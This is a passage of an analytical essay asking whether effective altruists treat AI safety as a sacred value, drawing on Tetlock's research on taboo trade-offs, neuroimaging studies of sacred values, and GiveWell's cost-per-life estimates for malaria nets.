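# Cost-effectiveness in effective altruism and the risk of treating AI safety as a sacred value

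## The question and the ideas it needs

Most parents take offense when asked what their child is worth in money. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) observed that people resist such questions partly because the answers are hard to work out, but also because they find the questions morally offensive. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities for donors, publishes figures that resemble an answer, though they are estimates of what it costs to save a life rather than what a life is worth. The September 2025 version of its *Our Top Charities* lists four programs that prevent children's deaths, at estimated average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. A donor can believe that a child's life is beyond price and still want to know that vitamin A supplements save one for about $3,500. But the figures do put lives and dollars on the same scale, which many people object to.

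GiveWell's work helped give rise to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare causes that most people would rather not, and they accept that funding one means not funding another. Over the past decade, many of them have come to think that advanced AI could destroy humanity and that preventing this deserves a large share of their money and working lives. The question is whether they still compare this cause with others or now protect it from comparison, as a parent would a child.

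### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that comparing it with ordinary, or "secular", goods is forbidden. A sacred value need not be religious. Their examples include racial equality for liberals and social democrats, and individual autonomy for radical libertarians. A non-religious, highly numerate community could therefore have one too. Sacralization is the process by which a cause or belief acquires this status.

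People who hold a value sacred believe that comparing it with other things does damage. Fiske and Tetlock call this "constitutive incommensurability". For example, if someone works out what salary would make up for losing a friendship, others think they have already failed as a friend. Difficulty of comparison alone does not make something sacred, since shoppers choose between apples and oranges without shame even though the two are hard to compare.

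Tetlock and colleagues note in a footnote that the infinite weight describes what a community declares, and that its members may act quite differently when they have to choose. Parents who call their children's safety priceless, for example, still drive them to the beach. This qualification matters for any attempt to find sacred values in a real community.

Trade-offs fall into three kinds, depending on whether the values on each side are sacred or secular. A routine trade-off sets one secular value against another. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, give the example of choosing between a job with a better salary and one with a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one. Tetlock and colleagues describe a hospital director who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or keep the money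 for equipment and doctors' salaries. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when the director has one liver and two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues found that participants thought worse of a director who agonized over whether to pay for Johnny's transplant, but better of one who agonized over which boy to save.

Whether a trade-off is taboo or tragic depends partly on how someone describes it. Better equipment and more talented doctors presumably save patients too, so the director who keeps the $1,000,000 may be choosing other lives over Johnny's. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has recast it as routine or tragic. Effective altruists recast such choices all the time, and they regard the new description as the accurate one, since money a donor spends on one child can't be spent on another.

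### Opportunity cost, expected value and existential risk

In economics, the opportunity cost of spending money is the best alternative the spender gives up. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, argue that donors tend to overlook it because they usually consider one charity at a time. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, considers an objection from Oxfam's chief executive that if the charity paid for schooling only where it was cheap, it would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Either choice leaves some children without a school, but choosing South Sudan leaves out 900 more. Effective altruists make such comparisons in terms of cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar.

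When the outcome is uncertain, they use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A program that is certain to save 100 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. A program with a 50% chance of saving 200 lives and a 50% chance of saving none has the same expected value, because 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 0 = 100. Schubert and Caviola regard the two as equally good because the hundredth life saved matters as much as the first, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think a donor may reasonably prefer the safer option. A small chance of a very large benefit can also have a high expected value. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, ten times that of either program.

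An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. The simplest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would also count, even with billions of people alive under it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not count if societies recovered. Concerns about existential risk from AI are usually about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop.

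### From charity evaluation to AI risk

Two former hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, followed in 2011. MacAskill (2019) writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that the movement got its name in December 2011, when seventeen people chose the name of a new umbrella organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism. His definition of effective altruism names no particular cause and consists of two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and acting on the findings.

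Effective altruism's early work focused heavily on global poverty and health. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes one member as saying that the movement began largely by scaling up existing anti-poverty programs, for which people believed they had strong evidence. The movement soon took up other causes. MacAskill's list of its achievements in 2016 includes mosquito nets that protected 6.5 million children, the release of 360 million hens from cages, and a push toward making AI safety a mainstream topic in machine learning. Taillandier and colleagues report that many of the movement's organizations have since shifted their focus from poverty to AI risk, and that critics see this as a departure from the original commitment to rationality.

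The movement's largest funder has a similar history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, as GiveWell (2017) records, became independent in June 2017. It has funded AI safety since 2015. On November 18, 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz at more than $4 billion. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organization now works with many donors besides Good Ventures and that outsiders kept confusing it with better-known organizations. The word "open" also fit less well than before. In the early years the staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they could not keep this up as the organization grew.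 They still count openness among their values, but outsiders now have less material to check how the funder reached a particular comparison.

Global health work still receives substantial funding. GiveWell (2026) reported $418 million in approved grants for the year to January 2026. But the place of AI in the movement is unsettled. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill wrote that some people expect effective altruism to fade as a separate AI safety movement rises, while others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed instead that effective altruists take on the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

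### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a culture of comparison keeps AI safety from becoming a sacred value. People who have learned to ask what a dollar could do elsewhere will ask the same about AI safety, and if AI risk ranks high, it will be because of a calculation that new evidence could overturn. Chappell says effective altruists are loyal to following the evidence, and their present causes are best guesses open to revision. Coefficient Giving says it compares causes before committing money, based on how many individuals each cause affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much further funding could achieve. If the hypothesis is right, effective altruists should be able to name findings that would lower AI's rank, and they should listen to people who claim to have them.

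Effective altruists also compare options within the cause. In the same memo, MacAskill judged that a newcomer to a neglected topic, such as the use of AI to seize political power, would generally add more than an extra person in technical safety work would. This is modest evidence for the hypothesis, because it doesn't question the priority of AI as a whole, and people can compare ways of serving a value even when they refuse to trade it against anything else.

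The rival hypothesis is that members came to treat existential risk as an exception. On this view, they still compare bed nets with vaccines and cage-free campaigns with cultured meat, but they won't weigh the one cause that concerns everyone's survival against others, and they think less of people who do. People inside and outside the movement have raised this worry. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a member warned against glorifying AI safety as the highest good. Crary (2023), an outside critic, charged that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, are "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people without threatening humanity's long-term prospects. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defined longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present concerns, so that the probability of extinction gets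 more weight than, for example, building a hospital.

Both of these criticisms may be fair, but neither quite amounts to a charge of sacralization. Someone who thinks that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than a hospital has compared the two and judged the hospital less important. To support the charge of sacralization, a critic would have to show that members refuse to make the comparison, or refuse to accept a result that favors the hospital.

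### Four ways a cause can escape comparison

People can exempt a cause from the usual weighing of costs and benefits for several reasons, and those who argue about AI safety often fail to distinguish these reasons.

The most direct is refusal. Suppose someone asks how many malaria deaths would be acceptable in exchange for cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the listener responds with disgust at the person who asked. The listener is behaving like the parent at the start of this section, and is objecting to the act of estimating rather than to a particular estimate.

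Swamping happens when one finite quantity is so large that it determines the result of every comparison that includes it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 quadrillion people (10<sup>16</sup>) will live if humanity survives, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion (10<sup>-12</sup>). The expected gain is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-12</sup>, or 10,000 lives. At $4,000 per life, GiveWell's estimate for seasonal malaria medicine, saving that many lives would cost $40 million, so the project is the better choice if it costs less than that. In practice this can look a lot like lexical priority, a ranking in which any gain in the first value, however small, beats every gain in the second. But unlike someone who gives extinction infinite weight, a person who does this calculation has a maximum price and can revise it when the estimates change. If the future population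 were a thousand times smaller, the expected gain would fall to ten lives, and the maximum price would fall to $40,000.

A funder can keep causes apart by giving each its own budget. Coefficient Giving's principles include allocating resources across several worldviews, meaning different sets of moral and empirical assumptions, and its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced one such commitment to global health. Once a funder has fixed the shares, its staff don't have to consider whether the money for each AI grant would have done more good if spent on mosquito nets. This protects global health funding from competition with AI as much as it protects AI funding. Somebody still has to compare the causes when setting the shares, but this happens earlier and less often, and outsiders may find it harder to see.

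Finally, it may be impossible to check the numbers. GiveWell (2021) says its staff have begun reviewing past grants, typically after two or three years, to see how well they met expectations. A funder of extinction prevention cannot do the same, because if no catastrophe happens, the world looks the same whether or not the grant helped. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said that very large expected values are "kind of like magic numbers". When the goal is something like reducing the probability of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking.

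Effective altruists have argued about this for years. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that favoring existential risk work requires telling a 10<sup>-15</sup> chance of success from a 10<sup>-50</sup> chance, which nobody can do. A defender of the field replied in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that the objection works only if the chance of useful work really is that small, and that Matthews had given no argument that it was even below one in a hundred. Chappell similarly argues that these estimates are rough and open to dispute, but that almost any reasonable set of values makes some of the work look extremely worthwhile. This seems a good reason to fund some of it, but a weaker reason to rank it above malaria nets by any particular margin, because the margin depends on numbers that nobody can check.

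Only refusal involves a sacred value in the strict psychological sense. Swamping is a feature of a calculation, and separate budgets are a management choice. Uncheckable numbers are part of the ordinary difficulty of comparing unlike things, which Fiske and Tetlock distinguished from moral objection. But with any of these, as with refusal, AI safety can keep its funding and rank whatever anyone learns about the alternatives. An observer therefore cannot tell from grant totals alone which of them is at work.

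They can also occur together. A person who in fact refuses to compare can offer a swamping calculation as the reason, and can't be forced to concede if nobody can check its inputs. One way to tell the difference is to change an input, for instance by arguing that the probability of an AI catastrophe is a hundred times lower than members suppose, and see how they respond. If they dispute the figure, or accept it and move some money, they are still comparing. In Tetlock's research, the signs of a sacred value are anger, harsh judgments of the other person's character and a wish to punish, which he combines into a single measure called moral outrage.

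## How sacred values block the weighing of costs

Psychologists often study people as amateur scientists, who want accurate beliefs, or as amateur economists, who want the best available outcome. Tetlock and colleagues argued that in some situations people act more like amateur theologians, who are trying to keep something pure. The open-mindedness that helps a scientist or an economist makes a theologian look disloyal. The researchers' sacred-value-protection model describes what happens after someone makes a forbidden comparison.

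### From forbidden comparison to moral cleansing

The alarm starts when an observer notices somebody weighing a sacred value against a secular one. Cultures differ in which comparisons cause alarm. Fiske and Tetlock distinguish four ways of running a relationship: sharing things within a group, deferring to rank, keeping things even between equals, and trading at a price. People usually object most when someone brings prices into a relationship that they think should run on sharing. They object much less when someone brings sharing into a relationship that they think should run on prices, and may even find it kind. A guest who offers to pay for dinner at a friend's house offends in a related way, because the host expected an invitation in return.

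People who see someone weigh a sacred value against money respond with moral outrage, which can also be directed at people who never made the comparison. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants about a student politician who refused to oppose funding for a campus group. The group had invited a speaker who wanted to let people buy and sell adoption rights. Participants who were angrier about such sales also tended to react more negatively to the politician, though the link was modest.

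People who consider trading off a sacred value may feel tainted even if they reject the trade, and they try to prove their loyalty, for example by volunteering for a cause that defends the value. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They expected that reading about someone else considering such a trade could be enough to trigger it, and that both outrage and cleansing would increase the longer anyone had thought about the trade.

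Constitutive incommensurability means that refusing to compare certain things is part of valuing them, so merely considering a trade can do harm. Suppose someone offers a husband $500,000 to leave his wife, and he spends a weekend working out whether that is enough before turning it down. His wife still has reason to be upset, because part of being married, as she understood it, was that he would never consider such an offer. The psychologists' phrase for this is "to compare is to destroy". Better data cannot answer this objection. If a critic thinks nobody should estimate the cost of saving a child, a charity evaluator cannot satisfy that critic by making its estimate twice as precise.

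### Which trades offended campus activists

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups that ranged from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. The researchers could firmly classify 90 of them as liberals (34), conservatives (30), Marxist socialists (14) or libertarians (12). The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house or paying a lawyer, and nine that the researchers expected most people to find taboo, including the sale of votes, body parts and adoption rights for orphans. Average outrage, measured on seven-point scales, was 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

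Socialists were more offended by routine trades than the other camps were, and liberals disliked paying for medical and legal services more than conservatives did. Libertarians felt almost no outrage at the taboo trades. Their written comments suggested that they saved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify new regulations.

The libertarian result rests on only 12 students, and the way they were selected made part of it likely. To count as libertarian, a student had to reject state interference in any form of consensual sex, so these students were unlikely to want to ban prostitution, one of the nine taboo trades. Their lack of anger is more informative, since people can oppose a ban on something and still find it disgusting.

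If the result holds up, it suggests that a community can lose the common aversion to putting prices on things, at least when its members share a belief that makes prices respectable. But losing that aversion does not rid a community of sacred values. In *The boundaries of the thinkable*, Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) give property rights as an example of a value that libertarians hold sacred. They also ask whether a good environmentalist could accept the low priority given to global warming by the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank the world's problems. Effective altruists' willingness to put a price on saving a child's life is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a low ranking for AI risk.

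The same experiment tested moral cleansing. The psychologists asked students whether they would volunteer to oppose a fictitious ballot proposition to legalize the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of trades and half answered after. Liberals and conservatives who had already read the list were more willing to volunteer, averaging about 5.6 out of 7 compared with about 4.4 for those who had not. The order made no difference to libertarians, who thought the sales were a good idea, or to socialists, who were strongly opposed either way.

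### Why long deliberation can look bad

In the second experiment, 228 people judged the hospital director, who had to choose either between Johnny's transplant and $1,000,000 or between Johnny and another boy. The psychologists also varied whether he saved Johnny and whether he decided quickly and easily or slowly and with difficulty.

When the director had to choose between saving Johnny and keeping the money, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money and 2.45 if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, outrage was nearly the same whichever he saved (3.72 for Johnny, 3.81 for the other). The time he took to decide affected outrage in both cases, but in opposite directions.

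| Average outrage at the director | Easy, quick decision | Hard, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or $1,000,000 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic: Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Tetlock and colleagues explain the reversal by what a delay seems to reveal about the director. If he thinks for a long time about whether to save a child or keep the money, he appears to believe the money might be worth more, whereas if he is choosing between two children, he appears to understand how serious the choice is. Participants were angriest (5.71) with the director who thought for a long time and kept the money, and least angry (1.51) with the one who saved Johnny at once.

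Participants judged the director who saved Johnny after long thought more harshly than the one who saved him quickly. Both directors made the choice most participants wanted, so they can't have been objecting to the outcome. They may have been making a sensible guess about his character, since a man who nearly chose the money might choose it next time. Tetlock and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why participants in this condition were especially willing to help a campaign for organ donation. That willingness also has a practical explanation, since they had just read that donors were scarce.

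People can also treat a fact or a probability as forbidden. In a third experiment, 199 students read about an insurance executive who had classed three towns as high-risk and three as low-risk. Liberals were most insistent on equal prices when they learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black. They were no more likely than other participants to dispute the statistics, but they said the company should not use them even if they were true. In a fourth experiment, participants set a premium themselves and then learned that risk was correlated with race. Liberals cut their price by an average of $190, and everyone else by $22.

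The liberals have a good case, since charging Black homeowners more would add to the effects of past discrimination. But their response shows that somebody can accept a number and still refuse to let it affect a decision. Disputes about AI safety often depend on a probability, and a member who treated the cause as sacred could condemn people for relying on a low estimate without finding any fault with the estimate itself.

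### How reframing loosens a taboo

Tetlock's work on organ sales shows how reframing can make a taboo trade acceptable. People softened their opposition when he convinced them that sales would save patients who would otherwise die, that the poor would get help buying organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. The trade then looks tragic instead of taboo because there are lives on both sides. Effective altruists reframe trades in the same way when they bring up opportunity cost.

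Reframing has limits, though. In his blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes a study in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every nonmarket method had failed. About 60% were still opposed. So perhaps a third of the opponents changed their minds once he had addressed their stated objections, while the rest either had other reasons or opposed the markets without needing a reason.

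A taboo can weaken when it conflicts with another norm, even if nobody deliberately reframes it. Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that individual decision-makers in wartime can stop feeling bound by taboos on certain weapons when those taboos conflict with other norms.

Officials who have to make taboo trade-offs usually try to hide them. According to Fiske and Tetlock, they obscure what they are giving up, pass the decision to someone else or put it off. Fiske and Tetlock add that explaining the trade-off honestly is probably the worst way to avoid blame. Caplan describes a study of attitudes to abortion that supports this. Politicians who acknowledged a complex trade-off lost the trust of their own side, which Tetlock called the "traitor" effect, and gained little from the other side. They did better only among people who were deeply ambivalent. If the same thing happens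 in other movements, members with doubts have a reason to keep quiet, and a lack of open disagreement about a cause is weak evidence that its supporters privately agree.

### Evidence from brain imaging

All of these studies rely on what people say about themselves or about imaginary cases. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, used real money and a brain scanner to look for a difference between sacred values and strong preferences. Their 43 participants, 32 of whom were scanned, read pairs of opposing statements. Some pairs were about trivial matters, such as preferring Coke or Pepsi, and others were about belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants chose one statement from each pair. Afterward they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or refuse to sell. The researchers classed a value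 as sacred if the participant refused.

On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale. When they first read the statements, before they knew about the auction, the ones they would later refuse to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which the researchers link with judging right and wrong, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link with recalling rules. Statements that participants later offered for sale produced more activity in parietal regions associated with costs and benefits. Six to fourteen months later, participants said they had based their choices on right and wrong for 73% of the sacred values and 28% of the others.

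Berns and colleagues concluded that people look up sacred values as rules instead of calculating what they are worth. But people who refused $100 might have accepted more. The researchers reply that few participants named prices near the limit, so a higher limit would have changed little. However, the prices some participants named are weaker evidence about those who refused to name one. Signing the paper also didn't commit anyone to do anything. And some brain regions usually associated with value, including the orbitofrontal cortex, showed no clear difference between sacred and non-sacred statements.

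In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) studied people with much more extreme commitments. They recruited 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group that the United Nations associates with Al Qaeda. In a brain scanner, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values, which they had refused to give up for any material reward, and 3.8 for the rest. They also answered faster for sacred values and showed less activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex that earlier research had linked with deliberate control and with weighing costs. The difference in brain activity remained when the researchers controlled for response time, emotional intensity and familiarity.

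The team then showed the men false figures that made other Pakistanis in Barcelona appear less willing to fight. The men lowered their own ratings by about as much for sacred values as for ordinary ones. They could apparently hold a value sacred and still be flexible about what they would do for it.

Hamid and colleagues had no comparison group of less radical people, and they measured stated willingness rather than behavior. Both teams also inferred a way of thinking from the location of brain activity, which is risky because one region can have several functions. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, for example, has well-known links with language. The two studies fit the idea that people decide about sacred values by rule, but they are too small and indirect to establish it. Neither provides a way to test whether effective altruists think about extinction this way.

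### Hanson's account: seeing the sacred from afar

The men in Barcelona adjusted their answers to what they thought their neighbors believed. This kind of agreement is central to a rival theory from the economist Robin Hanson. In *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, Hanson (2023) collected 68 features that writers have associated with the sacred, grouped them into seven themes and tried to explain most of them with two hypotheses. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that treating things as sacred binds a group together through a shared view of them. The second draws on construal level theory in psychology, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things in detail. Hanson proposes that people picture sacred things as if from a distance even when they are close.

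According to Hanson, this is because details cause disagreement. Two parents can easily agree that education matters, but they may find that they want different things when they discuss a particular school. In the blog post *Sacredness as unity induced abstraction*, he adds that members of a group mostly see one another's sacred choices from the outside, so each member learns to view their own choices that way too, to see what the others will see.

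Tetlock and colleagues also draw on Durkheim, and their account overlaps with Hanson's, but they think a group mainly guards what it holds sacred against contact with money and other secular goods. Hanson thinks the group guards against anything that would make members see the sacred thing differently, which could include a budget or a detailed plan even if nobody mentioned a trade. If AI safety were sacred in Hanson's sense, effective altruists might speak warmly about protecting humanity's future but become vague or impatient when asked what a particular grant was likely to achieve.

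That would be hard to distinguish from honest uncertainty, since nobody knows precisely what such a grant achieves. Hanson's theory also has less direct support than Tetlock's. Hanson began with a list of reported features of sacred things and looked for ideas to explain them, whereas Tetlock and colleagues predicted the effect of deliberation and then tested that prediction. Hanson's theory is still a useful warning against looking only at attitudes to money. He has argued that even efficiency can become sacred, which would be a problem for effective altruism because it values efficiency so highly.

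### Is a taboo more than strong disapproval?

A different challenge is that taboos may not form a separate category at all. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) gave 248 people a selection from 22 short scenarios, 18 of which described something potentially taboo. They measured disapproval in six ways. Some questions asked whether participants agreed with the proposal. Others asked whether it was right to put a dollar value on such a thing, or what saving would persuade them to accept it. If taboos were distinct, a scenario might have scored high on the questions about money without being the most disliked. Instead, the six measures had a median correlation of 0.95 across the scenarios. The researchers concluded that participants' answers reflected only how much they disapproved.

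The answers about money followed the same pattern. For the potentially taboo scenarios, the researchers classed 46% of responses as protests, because participants left the amount blank while rejecting the question, wrote zero despite their reservations, or asked for an absurd sum, in one case ten billion dollars. People who asked for a million dollars disapproved more, on average, than people who asked for a hundred thousand, though nobody could have expected to get either sum. They apparently used the figure to express how strongly they felt.

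Participants disapproved most of a car company that decided not to recall a defective model because repairs would cost too much for the few lives they would save. The company scored 18.51 on a disapproval scale that ran to 24, slightly higher than an insurer that charged Black and white customers different rates. Governments and charities regularly make this kind of cost-effectiveness calculation when they decide that some ways of saving lives cost too much, and effective altruists openly say they should. Participants may have disapproved partly because the company wanted to sell cheaper cars, whereas a charity that makes the same calculation wants to save more people elsewhere.

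Lichtenstein and colleagues kept the idea of taboo. They found that participants thought the worst proposals were also easy to judge, so they tentatively defined a taboo as something that provokes strong negative feeling and needs little thought. Hanselmann and Tanner had a similar result with 83 students who imagined making decisions themselves. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the students rated taboo choices at 2.34, routine ones at 2.89 and tragic ones at 5.25. Taboo choices still felt more unpleasant than routine ones. But one of the taboo choices was between flood defenses and a facelift for the square in a village that had just had a bad flood, and few people would find that hard even if they held nothing sacred.

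I find the challenge persuasive as far as it goes, since strong disapproval alone cannot show that a value is sacred.

However, the correlations compare averages for each scenario, so they could hide a minority of participants for whom a particular trade really was unthinkable. Identifying these people requires evidence of how they respond when the terms of a trade change, or when someone else stops to consider it.

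### Three signs to look for

The simplest sign of a sacred value is a refusal to say what would be enough to compromise it. Someone who holds a value sacred will reject every offer, or ask for a sum that nobody could pay. In a dispute over AI safety, the thing weighed against it might be a number of malaria deaths or a delay in curing a disease. Refusal is easy to observe but also easy to misread. Some participants left Lichtenstein and colleagues' question blank because they wanted more information, and a person who cannot estimate the effect of AI safety work may decline to give a figure for the same reason. Asking whether any amount would be enough helps, because the answer requires no estimate.

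Anger at people for deliberating is harder to explain without a sacred value, especially when they end up supporting the cause, as the hospital director did when he hesitated and then saved Johnny. If effective altruists thought less of a colleague who spent months considering whether AI safety deserved its funding and then concluded that it did, they could hardly be objecting to the conclusion. Even sharp criticism of a colleague's arguments would not be evidence of a sacred value, because people who are still comparing causes also want to get the comparison right.

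The idea of insensitivity to quantity comes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron's work on what he calls protected values. Lichtenstein and colleagues give his example of people for whom one abortion is as bad as 100. They also report a study by Baron and Leshner of objections to genetically modified wheat. Among respondents with strict protected values, 62% still refused a proposal when the chance of harm fell to one in ten million and the benefit became certain. The other 38% no longer refused, so even a value that people call absolute may have a limit.

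People overlook quantities in ordinary judgments too, so ignoring them is the strongest evidence of a sacred value when someone understands the numbers and still won't let them affect the decision. It also helps distinguish a sacred value from swamping. A donor who relies on a swamping calculation should pay 10,000 times as much to cut the risk of extinction by one in a hundred as by one in a million, while a donor who holds survival sacred may see no difference between the two.

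## How effective altruism puts a price on saving a life

In May 2026, GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys nets for national campaigns, will provide them between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) predicts that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, which is about $4,100 per death prevented.

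The grant pays for 92 million nets, or $3 per net. But GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, which doubles the cost to $6 per additional net. Without the grant, the Global Fund, an international body that finances much of the world's malaria work, would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the DRC. With the grant, it can spend that money on delivery alone. On these figures, preventing one death takes nearly 700 additional nets.

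### From a net to a life

GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on a charity that told donors a $10 net could save a life. The true cost is hundreds of times higher, mainly because most children who receive a net would have survived without one. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) goes through the calculation for Uganda. Delivering a net there costs $4.25. People use about 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each one, and 17% of the population is under five. The average net therefore protects about 0.19 young children (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), and protecting one child costs about $22.

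| Step | GiveWell's figure for Uganda | Result for $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting one more child under five | $22.15 | about 45,000 children |
| Years of protection from a net | 2 | about 90,000 child-years |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria without a net | 0.64% | about 576 expected deaths |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 51% | about 294 deaths averted |
| Cost per death averted before adjustments | $1,000,000 ÷ 294 | about $3,400 |
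| Reduction for what other funders would have done | 32% | about $5,000 |

The final adjustment is large because several big donors pay for nets. GiveWell put the chance that others would have replaced its money at 20% to 60%, depending on the country and the campaign. GiveWell is also unsure how other funders will react to the DRC grant, which makes it the largest funder of nets there. If they cut their own malaria budgets, the grant will save fewer lives than GiveWell predicts.

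GiveWell makes other adjustments for weak evidence. Children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults, but the evidence comes from two studies of historical eradication campaigns, so GiveWell cuts the estimated effect by 70%. The extra income still makes up 32% of the modeled benefits in Uganda, and GiveWell says it is nervous about relying on it so heavily. It also reduces the estimated effect of nets because mosquitoes have become more resistant to insecticide since the original trials. Some assumptions raise the estimate. In the 2023 analysis, GiveWell assumed that for every death recorded as malaria, the disease indirectly caused another 0.75 deaths that were attributed to other causes.

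An error in a single input can greatly change the estimate. In 2011, GiveWell investigated a published cost-effectiveness figure it had been relying on and found that mistakes had put it off by a factor of about 100. Since then it has done its own analyses. Its range for the malaria death rate in Uganda ran from 0.3% to 0.9%, which on its own was enough to move the program from 8 to 21 times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

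Before the DRC grant, GiveWell's researchers checked their model against a recent household survey. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how they compared families living near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a net campaign, while the model had implied a fall of at most about 14%. The match is encouraging, but the margin of error for that first year was wide enough to include no effect.

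GiveWell estimates that the DRC grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, a fixed standard for comparing programs. Its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, is 6 times the benchmark. The middle half of its estimates for the grant runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, so by its own analysis the grant has slightly more than a one in four chance of falling below the bar. The figure of $4,100 per life is therefore a best guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

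### Comparing a death averted with extra income

Cost per life saved is enough to compare nets with vaccines, but not to compare either with programs that mainly raise incomes or treat disabilities. To make those comparisons, GiveWell assigns units of value, called moral weights, to different outcomes. GiveWell (2025) gives a weight of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing a death gets 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot gets 30.

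GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Under GiveWell's weights, the cash transfers produce 15 units of value, the clubfoot treatment 240 (8 × 30) and the malaria program about 254 (2 × 127, the weight for children aged one to four). These totals leave out many secondary benefits. A modest change in the weights would put clubfoot treatment ahead of the malaria program, but only a very large change would make cash transfers match either one.

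The weights originally came from GiveWell's staff, who each proposed a set. In early 2019, the resulting weights were 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. Staff had thought hard about the question, but few of them knew much about the lives of the people they were trying to help. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organization, to ask people in similar circumstances.

Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, report on interviews with 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked them to choose between two programs for their community, described in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019). One program saved six young children and gave $1,000 to each of five extremely poor families. The other saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of a larger number of families. The researchers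 varied that number to find out how many families had to receive cash before people chose the program that saved one fewer child.

If someone kept choosing to save the sixth child, the interviewer offered 1,000 cash transfers and then 10,000. Even so, 37.8% of the sample never switched (52.1% in Ghana and 23.8% in Kenya). Some told IDinsight that lives and income cannot be compared morally. This looks a lot like a sacred value, and it does not seem to have been a misunderstanding. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes new pilots in 2025 that gave people more time to think and checked their understanding more carefully. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of transfers would be enough.

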